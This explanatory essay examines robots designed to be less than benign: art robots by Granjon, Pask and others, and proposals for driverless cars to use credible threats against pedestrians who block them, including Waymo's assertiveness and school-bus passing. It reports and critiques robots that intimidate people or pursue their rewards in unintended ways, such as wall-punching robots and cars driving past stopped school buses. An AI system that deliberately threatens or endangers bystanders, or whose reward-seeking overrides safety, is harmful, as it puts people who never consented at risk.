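
Granjon's case has four steps:

1. Engineers design social robots to serve people, as butlers, teachers, carers, receptionists or security guards.
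2. The service role restricts what these machines can do, and therefore what people can learn from meeting them.
3. Artists are largely free of the market and of scientific method, so they can try other kinds of machine.
4. Artists should therefore build robots with a full range of behaviour, aggressive as well as friendly, and let people interact with them.

Granjon wants people to learn about "machinic life", a term he takes from the scholar John Johnston. Johnston uses it for machines that can alter themselves and respond to changing situations, which until recently only living things could do. A receptionist robot might have some of these abilities, but its job gives it few chances to use them.

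The claim that service restricts machines relies on an analogy with electronics. A genetic algorithm can design a circuit by producing many variants, keeping those that score best on a test, and varying them again. The resulting circuits can look very different from anything an engineer would draw, and some work better, because engineers stick to tidy, modular designs that they can analyse. Granjon infers that similar habits will limit people who design a robot for a human job.

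The analogy supports only half of his argument. It shows that human habits can limit how a machine does something, but not that serving people is itself the limitation, because the evolved circuits still did a job that people had set. An engineer could evolve a very strange robot that was also a safe and considerate receptionist.

Wanting a robot to have a full range of behaviour also doesn't require wanting it to be dangerous. It could sulk, refuse, wander off or ignore people without being able to injure them. Granjon's main reason for including danger is symbolic. He writes that an aggressive potential is an important part of the metaphor, because any technology has harmful uses as well as helpful ones.

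Granjon sorts art robots into three kinds. Illustrative works only represent robots, for example in a video or a sculpture. Reactive robots have sensors and motors, but their makers have programmed every state they can be in. Evolutive robots learn and develop new behaviour from their encounters. Most robotic art is reactive, and he considers such machines closed and eventually predictable.

A reactive robot can surprise people because its program can include random choices, but it cannot change its own rules. If a visitor pokes a reactive robot every day for a week, it chooses from the same set of responses on the last day as on the first. An evolutive robot may have acquired a new response by then. Granjon therefore thinks that only evolutive machines can be truly open-ended, though a reactive machine can also become open-ended if a person supplies its responses.

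### Pask's maverick machines

Granjon takes as his model the British cybernetician Gordon Pask, who coined the term "maverick machine" for a machine that embodies a valuable principle or invention but departs from the mainstream of computer development. Pask's term does not imply danger, and Granjon added the idea that such a machine might also be aggressive.

Pask built his best-known example, *A Colloquy of Mobiles*, for the London exhibition Cybernetic Serendipity in 1968. Five motorised figures of fibreglass and metal, two "male" and three "female", hung from the ceiling over an area of four by five metres. They signalled to each other with light and sound. The males appeared to compete for the females' attention, and a female that received the right light responded with particular sounds and movements. Visitors could walk among them and join in with torches and mirrors.

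Pask wanted to keep the mobiles between two extremes. If they never resolved their conflicts, they would not organise themselves. If they shared all their information, they would become a single system and lose their individual character. Visitors with torches guarded against the second outcome by repeatedly disturbing whatever order the mobiles had reached. The mobiles could also carry on without visitors. The work was a great success with the public, according to *Accouplements électroniques*, a French essay on it, although Pask left little trace in the history of art.

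Norman White's *Helpless Robot* (1987–96), which Saunders and Gemeinboeck (2014) describe in *Accomplice*, was a public sculpture that asked passers-by to move it. If they helped, it made further demands and became increasingly abusive. Despite the abuse, it could not harm anyone because it relied on people to move it.

### Wheelchairs that write love letters

The media artist Mari Velonaki and a robotics group in Sydney made *Fish-Bird*, the artwork with the wheelchair-like robots. The two chairs represent characters who have fallen in love but can't be together for "technical" reasons. They move around each other and their visitors and print intimate messages, which fall to the floor. Most of the sensors that track people are in the room rather than on the robots. According to Scanlines, a media-art archive, the robots learn how visitors behave and choose their own actions, which would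 make the work evolutive in Granjon's sense.

Velonaki (2012) reports in *Multi-objective evaluation of cross-disciplinary experimental research* that the team recorded 35,000 encounters in five countries. Visitors stayed for six minutes on average. They spent significantly longer near the robots when the messages were more intimate, and some then stayed for over 20 minutes. Velonaki concludes that a robot's behaviour matters more than its appearance. The number of encounters is impressive, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Visitors who stay longer have time to receive more messages, so long visits may partly explain why the messages were more intimate. The team also did not show people a second pair of robots that looked different but behaved the same.

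*Fish-Bird* is only slightly non-benign. The robots' motives are obscure, but they are gentle. In the interview *Mari Velonaki* (Kekou, 2014), the artist explained that a sensor in each seat pauses the entire system if anyone sits down. She and her colleagues also consulted wheelchair users about how the chairs should move. The team's method of putting sensors in the room was later used to improve safety in places such as nursing homes.

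### How a robot gets bored with a wall

*Accomplice*, by the artist Petra Gemeinboeck and the computer scientist Rob Saunders, damages the building it is in. Its robots sit in the gap between a gallery's wall and a temporary wall in front of it. Each has a camera, a microphone and a motorised punch on a carriage, which moves along a rail seven or eight metres long and up and down a two-metre slide. The robots knock holes in the plasterboard, gradually breaking the wall open during an exhibition.

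The robots' program rewards them for taking interesting pictures but doesn't specify where they should punch. Saunders and Gemeinboeck define interest by novelty and surprise. Novelty is how much an image differs from everything the robot has seen before, for example because it contains a new colour or shape. Surprise is how unexpected an image is in a familiar situation, such as beside a landmark the robot has learned or after a particular action.

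To compare images, the robot uses a self-organising map, a grid of stored patterns that shift to resemble what the camera sees. For each new image the program finds the closest pattern and moves it some way towards the image. If it closes a fraction η of the gap each time, the gap d after n views of the same unchanging patch of wall is

dₙ = d₀(1 − η)ⁿ

With η at an illustrative value of 0.2, ten views reduce the gap to about 11 per cent of its original size. If novelty is proportional to the gap, the reward for looking at that patch falls by the same proportion, and the robot's "boredom" is only this fall in reward.

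The robot also has to learn what to do about it. It uses Q-learning, a standard method that keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of how much reward will eventually follow from taking action a in situation s. After each action the program corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received and s′ is the new situation. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action available there, γ sets how much future rewards count, and α sets how fast the estimate changes. In *Accomplice*, r is how interesting the picture is. Looking at a familiar wall gives little reward, while punching it produces something new to look at, so the estimated value of punching rises. The robots also learned to move only slightly between punches, which works better on plasterboard.

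Once the holes are large enough, the robots can see visitors through them. FACT, the Liverpool arts centre, describes the robots in *Accomplice* as following onlookers through the space. In Saunders and Gemeinboeck's less flattering account, visitors crowd up to the holes hoping to be seen, but the robots soon lose interest and go back to the wall. The equations suggest that this happens because a person who stands still and stares becomes familiar to the robots, just as a patch of plaster does.

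In ISEA Archives' *Panel Statement*, Gemeinboeck presents an earlier version, *Zwischenräume*, as a comment on surveillance, with the robots as voyeurs who watch for their own pleasure and not for a human operator. The physical risk to visitors is small in either version because the robots can't leave their rails. Visitors are still exposed to flying scraps of wall, dust and loud banging, and someone could put a finger in the wrong hole. Most of the damage is to the gallery, which agreed to it.

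### The robot that never bit anyone

Granjon intended Wild Robot Coy-B to be more dangerous than any of these. In 1974 the German artist Joseph Beuys shared a gallery in New York with a live coyote for three days, a performance he called *I Like America and America Likes Me*. Granjon planned to repeat it with a robot in the coyote's place. The robot would be curious, learn, and develop its own responses to the person in the room. Genetic algorithms would help shape its body and its program. It would have an arm with a gripper that could bite.

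*Wild Robot Coy-B*, Granjon's short history of the project, lists the robot as unrealised. He had the idea in 2007. In 2009 he and the Japanese artist Kanta Horio made a simple mobile machine with teeth, and that year he also approached a robotics laboratory in Lausanne. The talks ended abruptly when the laboratory's director realised that the robot might bite someone, which would be bad publicity for the laboratory and for robotics. In 2011 a small grant paid for a week's work with a programmer, which produced a toothless prototype that followed a coloured ball fairly well but was not fully convincing at recognising people. Granjon later found a willing roboticist at the University of Lincoln, but in 2015 their application for a research grant failed at the final stage.

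This history counts against the claim that artists are free to build what engineers can't. Granjon himself writes that a robot of this kind requires artists and scientists to work together. An artist who needs a laboratory's skills also needs its permission, and someone who needs a research grant must satisfy the people who award it. *Accomplice* shows that artists have some extra freedom, because no company could sell a robot that ruins walls. But that freedom seems to end roughly where the machine might injure a person. We have only Granjon's account of what happened in Lausanne, in which the director worried about the laboratory's reputation. An ethics board would probably have raised the risk of injury as well.

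Granjon has since moved away from such machines. He finished a doctorate in robotic art in 2022. His current interests are creative low technology, participation and ecology, according to Cardiff Metropolitan University's *Dr Paul Granjon*.

### Guido and Combover Jo

The robots that Granjon showed to the public were harmless, and their unfriendliness consisted mostly of jokes. *Guido and Am I Robot?* (Granjon, Hénaff and Dutech, 2018) describes both robots.

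Guido, a robot with the upper half of a small humanoid on a wheeled base, guided visitors around an exhibition at the MUDAM museum in Luxembourg from July 2015 to January 2016. It discussed 17 exhibits from a robot's point of view, with a slight superiority complex. It praised batteries as food, told visitors that humans were an obsolete species, and occasionally interrupted itself to swear gently. The museum's human guides had half-seriously feared for their jobs, but they stopped worrying when they saw that visitors, though curious at first, lost interest once they noticed how rigid the performance was.

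Guido was meant to answer questions through a hidden human operator, but the team ran out of money to train and pay one, and never finished the speech controls. Guido is therefore a useful comparison for seeing what impoliteness achieves by itself. Its insults were scripted, and visitors got bored with them.

*Am I Robot?*, first shown in Manchester in 2016, let visitors operate a purple robot named Combover Jo. The robot had a body made from an old projector and electrical cable for hair, and it roamed one floor of the gallery at up to half a metre per second. By default it avoided obstacles and spoke one of 200 prepared sentences at random. On the floor above, visitors could wander into an unmarked control room with a screen, a joystick, a keyboard and a microphone. When somebody touched the joystick, the robot switched to manual control and spoke whatever they typed, in the same voice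 as before.

Without an operator, Combover Jo held an adult's attention for about a minute at most. When a person controlled it, encounters became much longer and more complex. The robot could remark on visitors' clothes, follow them or call them by name. More than half of the visitors the team observed assumed that an AI program was controlling it, and some were astonished when it used their name but still didn't suspect a human. In 2018 Granjon and his colleagues thought that only a hidden person could make a robot this engaging, but a language model could now hold most of those conversations.

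The robot was close to benign. Its makers gave it a comical look to put people at ease, and its obstacle avoidance overruled the joystick when the robot came too near something. They also removed its hands, which kept catching on the walls. But they gave up legibility, because visitors on the lower floor couldn't tell whether they were talking to a machine and didn't know that strangers upstairs could see and hear them. The team replies that the trick is not a lie, since everyone is free to discover the control room. That is reasonable for visitors who find it, but those who leave without finding it have been fooled and observed without agreeing to either. The harm is slight, but it came from the arrangement that worked best with the public.

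### What danger adds

Harmless machines can evidently unsettle people. In *La Cour des Miracles* and *Hysterical Machines*, the artist Bill Vorn shows large metal robots that shake and convulse when people come near. Heidi Kumao has made two pairs of robotic legs modelled on a six-year-old girl's. One pair writhes on the floor, and the other stamps at unpredictable moments. In *Unproductive and Misbehaving Machines*, Alcubilla Troughton argues that such works can make people feel guilty or uncomfortable, or as if they had intruded on a world that isn't theirs. This critic's interpretation is plausible, but it isn't based on a survey of visitors.

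The best-documented harmless case is *Machine Ménagerie*, a set of pocket-sized robots that the engineer and artist Joseph Thibodeau built at a university gallery window in Montreal in 2019, where passers-by could watch. *Socially robotic* (Yolgormez and Thibodeau, 2021) calls them useless machines because they have no task. Some of them learn by trying to recognise the effects of their own movements. A small neural network turns sensor readings into motor commands. A second model estimates from the latest readings which command produced them, and the robot uses the difference between that estimate and the real command to adjust both models. The robot has to keep moving to sense itself, but every bump against a table leg or a hand throws off the estimate, so its behaviour never quite settles.

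These robots were unpredictable but could not hurt anyone, and people became fond of them. The gallery's staff called them co-workers and kept the installation running for months after the exhibition had closed. When a child asked what would happen if a robot lost an eye, Thibodeau pulled out its light sensor. The robot froze, then sped off between the chair legs more skilfully than he had thought it could. He and the child wondered whether they had hurt it, and felt so bad that they vowed never to do it again. Thibodeau allows that the escape may have been a coincidence.

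So unpredictability alone can produce attachment, guilt and a sense of an alien will. But a visitor who misreads one of Thibodeau's merely unpredictable robots loses nothing, and can go on believing whatever is most charming about it. Someone who misreads a robot that bites finds out at once. Granjon could argue that people will learn to read a strange machine properly only if mistakes hurt, as people who work with horses learn to watch the animals' ears. A dangerous robot would also reveal what people really believe about it, because putting a hand near its gripper is better evidence of trust than saying they trust it.

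This is the best reason for including danger, and it goes beyond Granjon's metaphor, but it justifies only mild danger. A hard pinch is enough to punish a misreading and can be repeated, whereas a serious injury would end the experiment. A researcher could test the idea with a comparison that nobody has yet run, using three versions of the same robot: one without a gripper, one with a gripper that pinches, and one with a gripper that looks fierce but closes softly. If people learned to predict the second robot better than the third, they would have learned something from real pain that they did not learn from the appearance of danger.

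Danger also limits how many people can learn from a robot. *Fish-Bird* had 35,000 encounters because visitors could walk freely among the robots. Coy-B would have met one performer at a time, and the audience would have needed protection from it. Velonaki made her humanoid Diamandini small and slender so that it would not seem threatening, yet in 3,682 interactions at a London museum only 88 people, about 2.4 per cent, hugged it or held its hand. The figure would presumably be even lower for a robot that bites, and those who did reach out would be an unusual group.

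Granjon might object that counting encounters is irrelevant because he is making art, not collecting data. He admires the cyberneticians for learning about a system by engaging with it instead of isolating it and repeating a measurement. One person could produce a rich account this way from three days with a learning machine. But if that person also designed the robot, he would know its habits better than any stranger, so his account would be a poor guide to how strangers would fare with it.

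### Danger with a stop button

A performance of Coy-B could have been open-ended even though someone would almost certainly have been standing by to switch the robot off. A boxing match has rules, a ring and a referee who can stop it, but nobody knows how it will go. Likewise, the robots in *Accomplice* can't leave their rails, but no one planned the pattern of holes. Furman's threat is real, but the performance isn't open-ended, since everyone who has seen the show knows how it ends.

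A supervisor who uses the button only to prevent an injury leaves most of the encounter open. If the supervisor intervenes whenever the robot does anything unexpected, this removes the behaviour that the performance exists to show, and the audience would see a tame robot and draw the wrong conclusion about what it can do.

Supervision is a bigger problem for Granjon's own definitions. If military robots don't count as non-benign machines because an operator is on standby, Coy-B doesn't count either when it has a stop button. Granjon would have to perform without the button or exclude weapons because of their purpose rather than their supervision.

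### Whose goals?

Granjon hopes that learning and evolution will make machines less human-centred, but people still choose the machines' goals. Saunders and Gemeinboeck designed their robots to seek novelty and surprise, drawing on Daniel Berlyne's 1960 psychology of curiosity for the idea of surprise. A person also has to write the score that a genetic algorithm uses to select designs. If Granjon scored the variants of Coy-B by how long they held an audience's attention, he would be selecting for robots that entertain people. Even the gripper reflects a human association of wildness with biting.

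These objections rule out a machine free of all human influence, but Granjon makes the more modest claim that evolvable design would limit the human bias. People can choose a goal without foreseeing the results of pursuing it, as when a reward for interesting pictures led to a ruined wall. Machines designed by people also need not serve them. The robots in *Accomplice*, for example, are not required to please anyone. That is enough for an interesting artwork, but hardly enough for the encounter with a truly alien form of life that Granjon sometimes seems to promise.

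Yolgormez and Thibodeau say that they wanted to change people's assumptions about robots more than to build better ones. This gives up the claim about machines, so it doesn't matter who chose the algorithm, but the algorithm itself may also hardly matter. They admit that how somebody introduces the robots affects a first meeting more than how the robots work, though they think this changes as people spend longer with them. Edward Ihnatowicz noticed something similar with *The Senster*, a huge moving sculpture from 1970. It followed a few simple rules, but the complicated behaviour of the crowd around it made it look intelligent, and people watched it as they would an animal in a zoo.

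Experimental evidence points the same way. *Autonomous and Intrinsically Motivated Robots for Sustained Human-Robot Interaction* compares a robot that generates its own behaviour, somewhat as Thibodeau's do, with a carefully designed baseline robot. In the last of three studies, participants found the two almost indistinguishable and similarly animated. But in all three, they rated the self-motivated robot as significantly warmer, meaning more friendly and trustworthy. This counts against Granjon's expectation that machines with their own motives will seem alien. People may not notice that a robot is open-ended, and if its open-endedness affects them at all, it may make them like the robot more.

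Gemeinboeck and Saunders reject the servant role for robots without threatening anyone. Their performance installation *Alloyed Bodies*, which premiered in 2024, combines dancers with machine-like objects that don't imitate people. ISEA Archives' *Machine Movement Lab* presents it as a challenge to the ideas that confine robots to "mimicry and servitude". Gemeinboeck and Saunders share Granjon's complaint about social robots, but they rely on movement rather than the threat he wanted.

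## Driverless cars that do not always give way

Granjon wanted a threatening robot for what people might learn from it, but some engineers who work on driverless cars want a threat for a more practical reason. If pedestrians know that a car will always stop for them, they can keep stepping in front of it, and in a busy street the car may never get through. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. The name dates from 2010, when it described a robot that stands still in a crowd because its software rates every path as unsafe.

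*Evaluating Pedestrian Interaction Preferences with a Game Theoretic Autonomous Vehicle* (Camara, Dickinson and Fox, 2021) describes early evidence of the problem from trials of driverless minibuses in European cities. The minibuses stopped whenever anyone stepped in front of them. After a few days, some pedestrians seemed to have learned this and stepped out on purpose, about once every three hours. This was a nuisance, but it fell far short of preventing the minibuses from moving at all.

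Camara and Fox (2022) argue in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* that a car that always yields will make no progress in a busy area if every pedestrian takes every chance to go first. Human drivers avoid this problem because pedestrians can't be sure a driver will stop. Camara and Fox conclude that a driverless car may also need a credible threat of hitting people, or of doing something less serious that pedestrians would dislike.

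### Sequential chicken

The argument is based on sequential chicken, a mathematical model that Fox, Camara and colleagues introduced in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (2018). The model is named after the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses face.

In the model, a car and a pedestrian move at right angles towards a spot where no sign or marking gives either of them priority. They move on a grid in turns, and on each turn they simultaneously choose whether to move one square (slow) or two (fast). Each turn of delay carries a small penalty, and a collision carries a much larger one. Neither can steer, stop completely or signal, so each learns about the other only from the other's position.

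Suppose the car is y squares from the collision point and the pedestrian is x squares away. The value of that situation, v(y, x), is what each side can expect to gain or lose if both play as well as possible from then on. It depends on the four situations that the next turn could produce:

| | Pedestrian slow | Pedestrian fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Car slow** | v(y−1, x−1) | v(y−1, x−2) |
| **Car fast** | v(y−2, x−1) | v(y−2, x−2) |

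This is a small game with two choices for each side, and its solution gives v(y, x). Each of the four entries is the value of another such game, one turn later. For example, if the car is four squares away and the pedestrian three, and the car goes fast while the pedestrian goes slow, both end up two squares away. If both then go fast, they collide.

Both sides always move forward, so the chain of games must end, either in a crash or with one side safely across. A computer therefore starts from these endings, whose values are given, and works backwards to find a value and a best strategy for every pair of distances.

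When one side is clearly closer, the other has good reason to let it pass. When both are equally far away, they face identical situations and have no way to agree on who goes first, so each has to choose at random, with a probability of slowing down that rises as they get closer. Occasionally neither slows down enough. Fox and colleagues showed that if position is the only signal, the best strategies for both sides must include some chance of a collision.

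### A single meeting

The logic is easier to check in a version with only one turn, in which each side either waits or goes. A side that waits loses 1, whatever the other side does. A side that goes loses nothing if the other side waits, and C if both go and collide.

If the car goes with probability p, a pedestrian who goes faces an expected loss of pC, while one who waits loses 1. The pedestrian is indifferent when pC = 1, so p = 1/C. The same calculation applies to the car, so in this equilibrium each side goes with probability 1/C and they collide with probability 1/C². If a crash is 100 times as bad as waiting, each goes in 1 per cent of meetings, and one meeting in 10,000 ends in a crash.

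That rate would be terrible in real traffic. Waymo's robotaxis drive more than 4 million miles a week (Waymo, 2026), and if every mile brought one such meeting, they would hit 400 people a week. A realistic C is far greater than 100, which makes crashes much rarer but also means the car almost never goes. The full model does better because the two sides choose again every turn, and once one has edged ahead, the other has a reason to wait.

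The single meeting has two other equilibria. In one, the car always goes and the pedestrian always waits. In the other, the pedestrian always goes and the car always waits, which is the frozen robot. A car maker could try to escape the frozen equilibrium by publicly committing its cars to go in, say, 2 per cent of meetings. With C at 100, a pedestrian who went would face an expected loss of 2, against 1 for waiting, so fully informed and rational pedestrians would always wait and never be hit. The victims would be people who had not heard of the policy, misjudged the car or could not stop themselves, such as toddlers or drunk people.

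The choice of equilibrium also affects who gives way. Camara and Fox assumed that the two sides would lose different amounts in a crash, and found that the weaker side, with more to lose, yields more often. They remark that this can make it rational for an impatient driver to buy a heavy SUV, and suggest taxes or other penalties to prevent an arms race. The one-turn game gives the opposite result, because each side's probability of going depends on how much the other side would lose. If the pedestrian would lose 10,000 in a crash and the car 100, the pedestrian goes once in 100 meetings and the car once in 10,000, which few pedestrians would find plausible. Fox and colleagues had to propose a new rule for choosing among equilibria, and the model's predictions depend on whether that rule is right.

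### Rare crashes or frequent annoyances

Mathematically, the penalty for going first does not have to be a crash. If a pedestrian saves 1 unit by pushing in, and the car imposes a penalty of s units with probability p, the penalty deters the pedestrian only if ps is at least 1, so p must be at least 1/s.

If the time a pedestrian saves by making the car give way is valued at 1, a crash valued at 10,000 is enough to deter them if it happens at least once in 10,000 times. A soaking valued at 20 has to happen at least once in 20 times, and a fright valued at 2 at least once in two. A penalty valued at less than the time saved can't deter anyone, even if the car applies it every time.

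Small penalties, which Camara and Fox call small negative utilities, are preferable because their worst outcome is much less severe. At the minimum needed to deter people from pushing in, the probability of a penalty times its severity is always the same (ps = 1), so the average penalty is the same whether penalties are rare and severe or frequent and mild. A designer can therefore choose between killing somebody very rarely and annoying people often, and on any reasonable view annoying them is better.

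A small penalty also has to be visible and predictable. People can't respond to a one-in-20 chance they don't know about, so they would have to learn of it from experience or from other people. Frequent penalties may be easier to learn about, since a regular commuter would soon find out about a car that sprays water but might never see a crash.

### What people think a crash is worth

To use the model in a real car, engineers need to know how pedestrians weigh delay against collision. Camara and Fox describe a series of attempts to measure this, beginning with a board game. In a later version, pairs of volunteers walked towards each other in a laboratory while a laser scanner tracked them. Their choices fitted the model fairly well, with 11 per cent of actions departing from the best strategy. But the volunteers behaved as if a collision were about as bad as losing three seconds. The researchers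 attributed this to the fact that bumping into someone in a laboratory does little harm, and that the volunteers treated the exercise as a competition.

Camara and colleagues then had eleven people walk towards a road in virtual reality as a car approached from 40 metres away. The car followed the sequential chicken strategy, travelling at 30 kilometres per hour or slowing to 15, but never stopping. In 55 encounters, participants crossed in front of it only six times.

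The best-fitting values were −330 for a crash and 0 for time saved. The researchers conclude that people valued avoiding a crash 330 times as much as saving a moment, but dividing by zero does not give a finite ratio. They also acknowledge that they may not be able to distinguish −330 from minus infinity with their data. A safer interpretation is that the participants accepted almost any delay to avoid the virtual car.

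That caution may have been due as much to the task as to fear of cars. Participants didn't have to be across the virtual road by a set time, so they had little reason to hurry. The timing was also tight. Walking at 1 metre per second, they would reach the car's path after about four seconds, and a car that didn't slow down would arrive less than a second later. Waiting was sensible even for someone only moderately afraid of being hit.

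Two smaller experiments are more informative about yielding. In the first, nine people met a car with the same speeds and crossed in 12 of 130 meetings (9 per cent). In the second, six people in a park met a smaller vehicle that could slow to 4 kilometres per hour, and they crossed in 30 of 88 meetings (34 per cent). Camara and colleagues attribute the difference to the lower speed, which fits the idea that people take advantage of a vehicle that gives way more. But the vehicle and the surroundings also changed, and with so few people, one or two bold ones could have produced much of the difference.

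If people really will do almost anything to avoid a collision, the chance that a car's sensors or brakes might fail should be enough to stop them stepping in front of it, with little need for a deliberate threat. The minibus trials suggest that this fear wears off, since people began stepping out only after watching the vehicles for a few days. Similarly, the few people who crossed in the first virtual-reality experiment usually did so after several trials, once they had learned how the car behaved.

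### Water, horns and personal space

Small penalties under discussion for people who deliberately block a driverless car include spraying them with water, embarrassing them with the horn, as human drivers do, and showing their picture on a billboard. Camara and Fox cite reports that Chinese authorities have sprayed jaywalkers with water in Hubei province and displayed their pictures publicly in Shenzhen. Asking people to move, as some service robots do, would be gentler.

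Camara and Fox prefer to make pushy pedestrians uncomfortable by driving into their personal space. In 1966 the anthropologist Edward Hall divided the space around a person into four zones. The intimate zone extends to 0.45 metres, the personal zone to 1.2 metres and the social zone to 3.6 metres, with the public zone beyond. A car that stopped one metre from someone's knees would not touch them but would be unpleasant to stand in front of. The car would estimate what people find uncomfortable, as a deferential robot does, but would use the estimate to cause discomfort rather than avoid it.

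To plan such an approach, a car has to know when discomfort turns into danger. Camara and Fox divide the space in front of an approaching car into three zones according to who can still prevent a collision. In the crash zone, closest to the pedestrian, nobody can. It extends to

d_crash = v₂t₂ + v₂² / (2μg)

where v₂ is the car's speed, t₂ its reaction time, μ the friction between its tyres and the road, and g the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 metres per second squared). The first term is how far the car travels before it starts braking, and the second is its braking distance.

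In the escape zone, furthest away, the pedestrian can get clear without any help from the car. It begins at

d_escape = v₂t₁ + w₂v₂ / v₁

where t₁ is the pedestrian's reaction time, v₁ the pedestrian's speed and w₂ the width of the car. The pedestrian needs t₁ to react and w₂/v₁ to walk across the car's path, and the formula gives the distance the car covers in that time.

The trust zone lies between the two distances, where the car can still stop but the pedestrian can no longer get out of the way. Anyone there depends on the car's decision, whether or not they trust the car.

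In this example, a car two metres wide travels at 30 kilometres per hour (8.3 metres per second) with a friction coefficient of 0.7. The car and the pedestrian each take one second to react, and the pedestrian walks at 1.4 metres per second. The car covers 8.3 metres during the reaction time and 5.1 metres while braking, so d_crash is 13.4 metres. It would cover 11.9 metres in the time the pedestrian takes to walk its width, so d_escape is 8.3 + 11.9 = 20.2 metres. The trust zone is the difference, nearly seven metres.

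Somebody who walks half as fast has to rely on the car from 32 metres away, so the same approach threatens an old person more than a young one. Faster electronics do not help the pedestrian escape. If the car reacts in 0.2 seconds, the crash zone shrinks to 6.7 metres, but the escape zone still starts at 20.2 metres. The trust zone between them doubles in length, because the outcome now depends on the car in situations where a collision used to be inevitable.

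The formulas also show that a car can safely threaten someone's personal space only at low speed. With a one-second reaction time, a car that comes within 1.2 metres of a person can still stop in time only if it is travelling at about 4 kilometres per hour or less. With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, the limit is about 10 kilometres per hour. Invading personal space might therefore suit a delivery robot or a taxi moving slowly through a crowd, but not a car on an ordinary street.

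Camara and Fox report that when the car moves at walking pace, their model reproduces the size of Hall's social zone to within 4 per cent. They suggest that these distances may exist because of the trust people need in one another when they move about. However, the fit depends on the inputs. With the one-second reactions and two-metre car used above, and both sides moving at 1.1 metres per second, the trust zone runs from 1.2 to 3.1 metres, compared with 1.2 to 3.6 metres for Hall's social zone.

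### Objections to threatening pedestrians

Camara and Fox raise the most serious legal problem themselves. If engineers program a car to collide with people occasionally, a court might treat a death as premeditated rather than accidental. Every car maker accepts that its cars will eventually hit somebody, but it tries to prevent each collision. A maker could not use that defence if its car could have braked but did not because the program had randomly selected "go". Camara and Fox respond with the small penalties, which are a good answer as far as killing is concerned.

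Even small penalties raise the question of consent, because pedestrians are bystanders who never agreed to be sprayed or frightened so that a taxi passenger could arrive sooner. Camara and Fox compare this with a Facebook experiment that made some users sadder by showing them negative posts, and that was widely criticised when it came to light in 2014.

A car can't reliably distinguish a prankster from someone who is confused, has dropped their keys or has the right of way. One possible reply is that people already put up with horns and impatient drivers, and that anyone who blocks a road for fun delays everyone behind them, but this justifies penalising only deliberate obstruction. For delivery robots, the EU's rules on psychological stress from machines would probably also make it hard to defend deliberately frightening people.

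Road-safety campaigners reject the basic idea. In *Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety (PACTS) Response to the Law Commissions*, Norbury argued that automated vehicles must make pedestrians and other vulnerable road users feel safe, and should not pass close to them, drive at them fast or brake harshly, except in an emergency. A car that enters people's personal space to discourage them does much of what this policy forbids.

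The model leaves out much of what happens on real roads, where cars steer, stop and flash their lights, and pedestrians glance, wave and hesitate. Camara, Fox and others recorded people crossing at a junction near the University of Leeds and coded 74 features of each encounter, from head turns to the weather. Fox and colleagues expected additional signals to reduce the chance of a collision.

Signals can settle who goes first when both sides want to avoid a crash. They work less well against someone determined to go first, because a light showing that the car is about to move won't deter them if the car always stops. But at 30 kilometres per hour, a car that needs a second to react can't stop for someone who steps out ten metres ahead, however it is programmed. The risk of being hit is already a credible threat at ordinary driving speeds, so freezing should mainly affect slow vehicles, such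 as shuttles and delivery robots.

Fines could also deter pedestrians, so that the car does not have to. As with any other penalty, a fine 100 times as bad as the delay has to follow at least one offence in 100 to work. Driverless cars carry cameras and could report offenders much more often than that. In Shenzhen, according to Camara and Fox, the authorities have tried using face recognition to send fines to jaywalkers. This approach avoids physical threats to anyone, but it uses every taxi for surveillance. It also requires the pedestrian to have broken a law, and Great Britain has no general offence of jaywalking.

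In Britain, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission cited the sequential chicken model in their consultation paper *Automated Vehicles* (2018). They asked whether automated vehicles should ever be allowed to edge through pedestrians, as TransportXtra reported in *Law review for automated vehicles* (2018). They also asked whether such vehicles should ever mount the pavement or slightly exceed the speed limit. Human drivers do all three, but the programmer of an automated vehicle has to permit or forbid them in advance.

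The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. That standard leaves some room for edging forward at walking pace, as careful drivers do when a crowd spills into the road after a football match, but not for a deliberate risk of running somebody over.

### Waymo becomes "confidently assertive"

Waymo's cars in San Francisco had a reputation for extreme politeness until 2025, when people began to notice them driving more assertively. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, confirmed the change in the Wall Street Journal article *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025). He said that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive" and could not otherwise have expanded in such a busy city. He also said that cars that are too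 passive become disruptive.

The people Bindley interviewed described several kinds of assertiveness. One woman saw two Waymos change lanes together in a tunnel where she had never seen anyone do so. A frequent passenger said that the cars now got round obstacles as well as an Uber driver would, but sometimes passed other vehicles alarmingly closely. When Marc Schreiber walked over a crossing, the waiting Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had cleared its front. It had given way to him, and he does not seem to have been in danger, but it no longer allowed him the extra moment he needed to feel comfortable.

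Waymo also gave the cars more freedom with traffic rules. Ludwick gave the example of a delivery truck blocking a lane. A human driver would cross a double yellow line to get round it, and Waymos now do the same. He argued that the rules can conflict, since drivers must not obstruct traffic either. Bindley also reported a case that this argument doesn't cover. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo that had made a U-turn in front of a no-U-turn sign. They could not issue a ticket, because California law at the time required that it go to a driver.

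None of this shows that Waymo uses sequential chicken or deliberately accepts some chance of hitting people. A car can make much better progress just by taking gaps that it used to leave and moving off sooner. Such a car is an assertive robot, designed to defer less to other people's comfort without making them less safe. Its passengers agreed to the ride and benefit from the change, which also helps drivers who would otherwise be stuck behind it. Pedestrians such as Schreiber did not agree to it, although they may also benefit if the cars cause less congestion.

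### School buses

American drivers must generally stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025 Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to stop. The Austin school district counted 19 illegal passes in a letter that The Robot Report described. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Five happened after Waymo had assured the district that a software update would fix the problem.

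In a filing with the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Waymo explained why its cars sometimes stopped for a school bus and then drove on (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). Waymo had designed its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was holding the bus up, and drove on to get out of its way.

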